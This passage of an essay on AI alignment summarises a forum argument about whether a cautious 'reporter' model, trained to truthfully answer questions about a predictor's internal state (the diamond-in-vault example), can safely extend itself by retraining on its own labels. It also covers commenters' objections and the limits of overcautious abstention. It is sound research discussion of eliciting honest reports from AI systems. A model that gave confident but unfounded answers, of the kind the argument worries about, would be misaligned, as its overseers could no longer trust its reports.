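If judgements about procedures also depend on wording, people need another procedure for choosing between procedures. Shah's assistant moves up a level in this way, but eventually it has to settle for an average or a random choice.

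Comparisons between familiar procedures, such as hearing both sides or only one, are probably more reliable than verdicts about bred servants. The framing experiments mostly tested judgements about cases, so they don't show whether this is true. A designer could run the same tests on judgements about procedures and let the model rely only on those that stay the same when the framing changes.

### Can a cautious model teach itself?

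Asking people is slow, and so is waiting for them to reflect, so a designer might prefer to let the model label a few new cases it is sure about, retrain on its own labels, and repeat. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a forum write-up, argues that this method would work implausibly well if it worked at all, which is a reason to doubt it.

The main example is a diamond in a vault. One program, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's sensors will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computation and answers yes or no to "is the diamond in the vault?" The argument needs five premises:

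1. The question has a correct answer in every case under consideration.
2. There is an easy set of cases that people can recognise and answer perfectly.
3. Given correct labels from an easy set, the method finds a reporter that never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no". (It may answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", which is its way of being cautious.)
4. The reporter answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.
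5. As long as any "yes" cases remain outside the set, somebody can find a predictor whose computation contains what such a reporter needs.

Each new "yes" must be correct by the third premise, so the designer can add that case to the easy set. The larger set meets the same conditions, so the designer can keep repeating the method until every "yes" case is in the set. Every other case must then be a "no", so the reporter can answer everything.

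The second half of the argument is informal. In unfamiliar cases, people often have to adjust a concept before they can apply it, and how they adjust it depends on their goals. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have extended the distinction in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A reporter that answered everything would need information about such purposes, but the easy cases were all factual questions about things like diamonds. The write-up gives this as a reason to suspect that no method can satisfy the third and fourth premises using easy cases alone, but it doesn't prove it.

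The same could happen with the question of whether a being is free to leave. The easy cases involve locked and unlocked doors. Later ones involve beings that can't afford to leave, and eventually beings bred never to want to. At some point, the answer depends on why we care about freedom.

Several commenters replied that retraining can't create information, so any information in the final model must already have been in the easy cases. One described two possible worlds with the same easy labels but different correct answers in some new case, where a safe reporter can't answer "yes" however often it is retrained. A defender of the write-up objected that this would also rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, and suggested that the repeated steps might just be a slow way of extracting everything the easy cases contain. But an ordinary classifier is allowed some errors. Because a safe reporter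 must never be wrong, the commenter's argument seems decisive for the bred servant, about whom the rival rules disagree.

Errors also accumulate. One commenter imagined a system with 20 on-off switches, half of whose million or so settings are safe. If the system labels the safe settings one at a time and errs once in 1,024 decisions, the chance that it labels them all correctly is about 1 in 10²²³. The defender proposed combining reporters trained on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accepting a "yes" only when they agree. The commenter answered that no two sensors are completely different. This remedy is harder to apply to value models, since all their labels come from human judgement.

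A probabilistic version avoids the paradox by making the model less confident as it moves further from the original labels. If each step keeps 99% of the previous confidence and the model abstains below 90%, it can take ten steps before it must stop.

Other replies attacked the premises. One commenter noticed that the argument starts with questions with clear answers and ends with cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. The fifth premise is very hard to believe if the set includes those cases, and if it excludes them, it is less surprising that the reporter can answer the rest. Another commenter rejected the fifth premise outright because nothing guarantees that a suitable predictor will always exist.

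The process may also continue forever while making little progress. Suppose a program can tell whether short, simple Hungarian essays are about astrology. It can extend itself to longer documents by removing a blank space from the end and classifying what is left. Each repetition covers documents with one more blank space, so there is always a new case, but the program never learns to classify a difficult essay. The defender accepted that the fourth premise might have to require progress on a fixed share of the remaining cases.

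The simplest reply is that a cautious model could accept whatever follows safely from the easy cases and call the rest ambiguous. A planner could still protect the diamond by choosing plans in which it is clearly in the vault.

According to the write-up, deciding when to stop also requires knowledge of human values. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. Mirroring a diamond or rotating the dog would do no harm. To identify why mirroring the dog is different, a model that had learned only that rotation is safe would need some information about what people want for dogs.

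The model could abstain on every mirror-image case, including the diamond. This would give up a harmless case, but it wouldn't require knowing which mirror images matter. An overcautious border therefore requires less knowledge of human values than an exact one, but it still requires some, because a model that also abstained on every rotation would be useless. People can supply that knowledge by checking a sample of the new cases before each round of retraining, but only where their own judgements are reliable.
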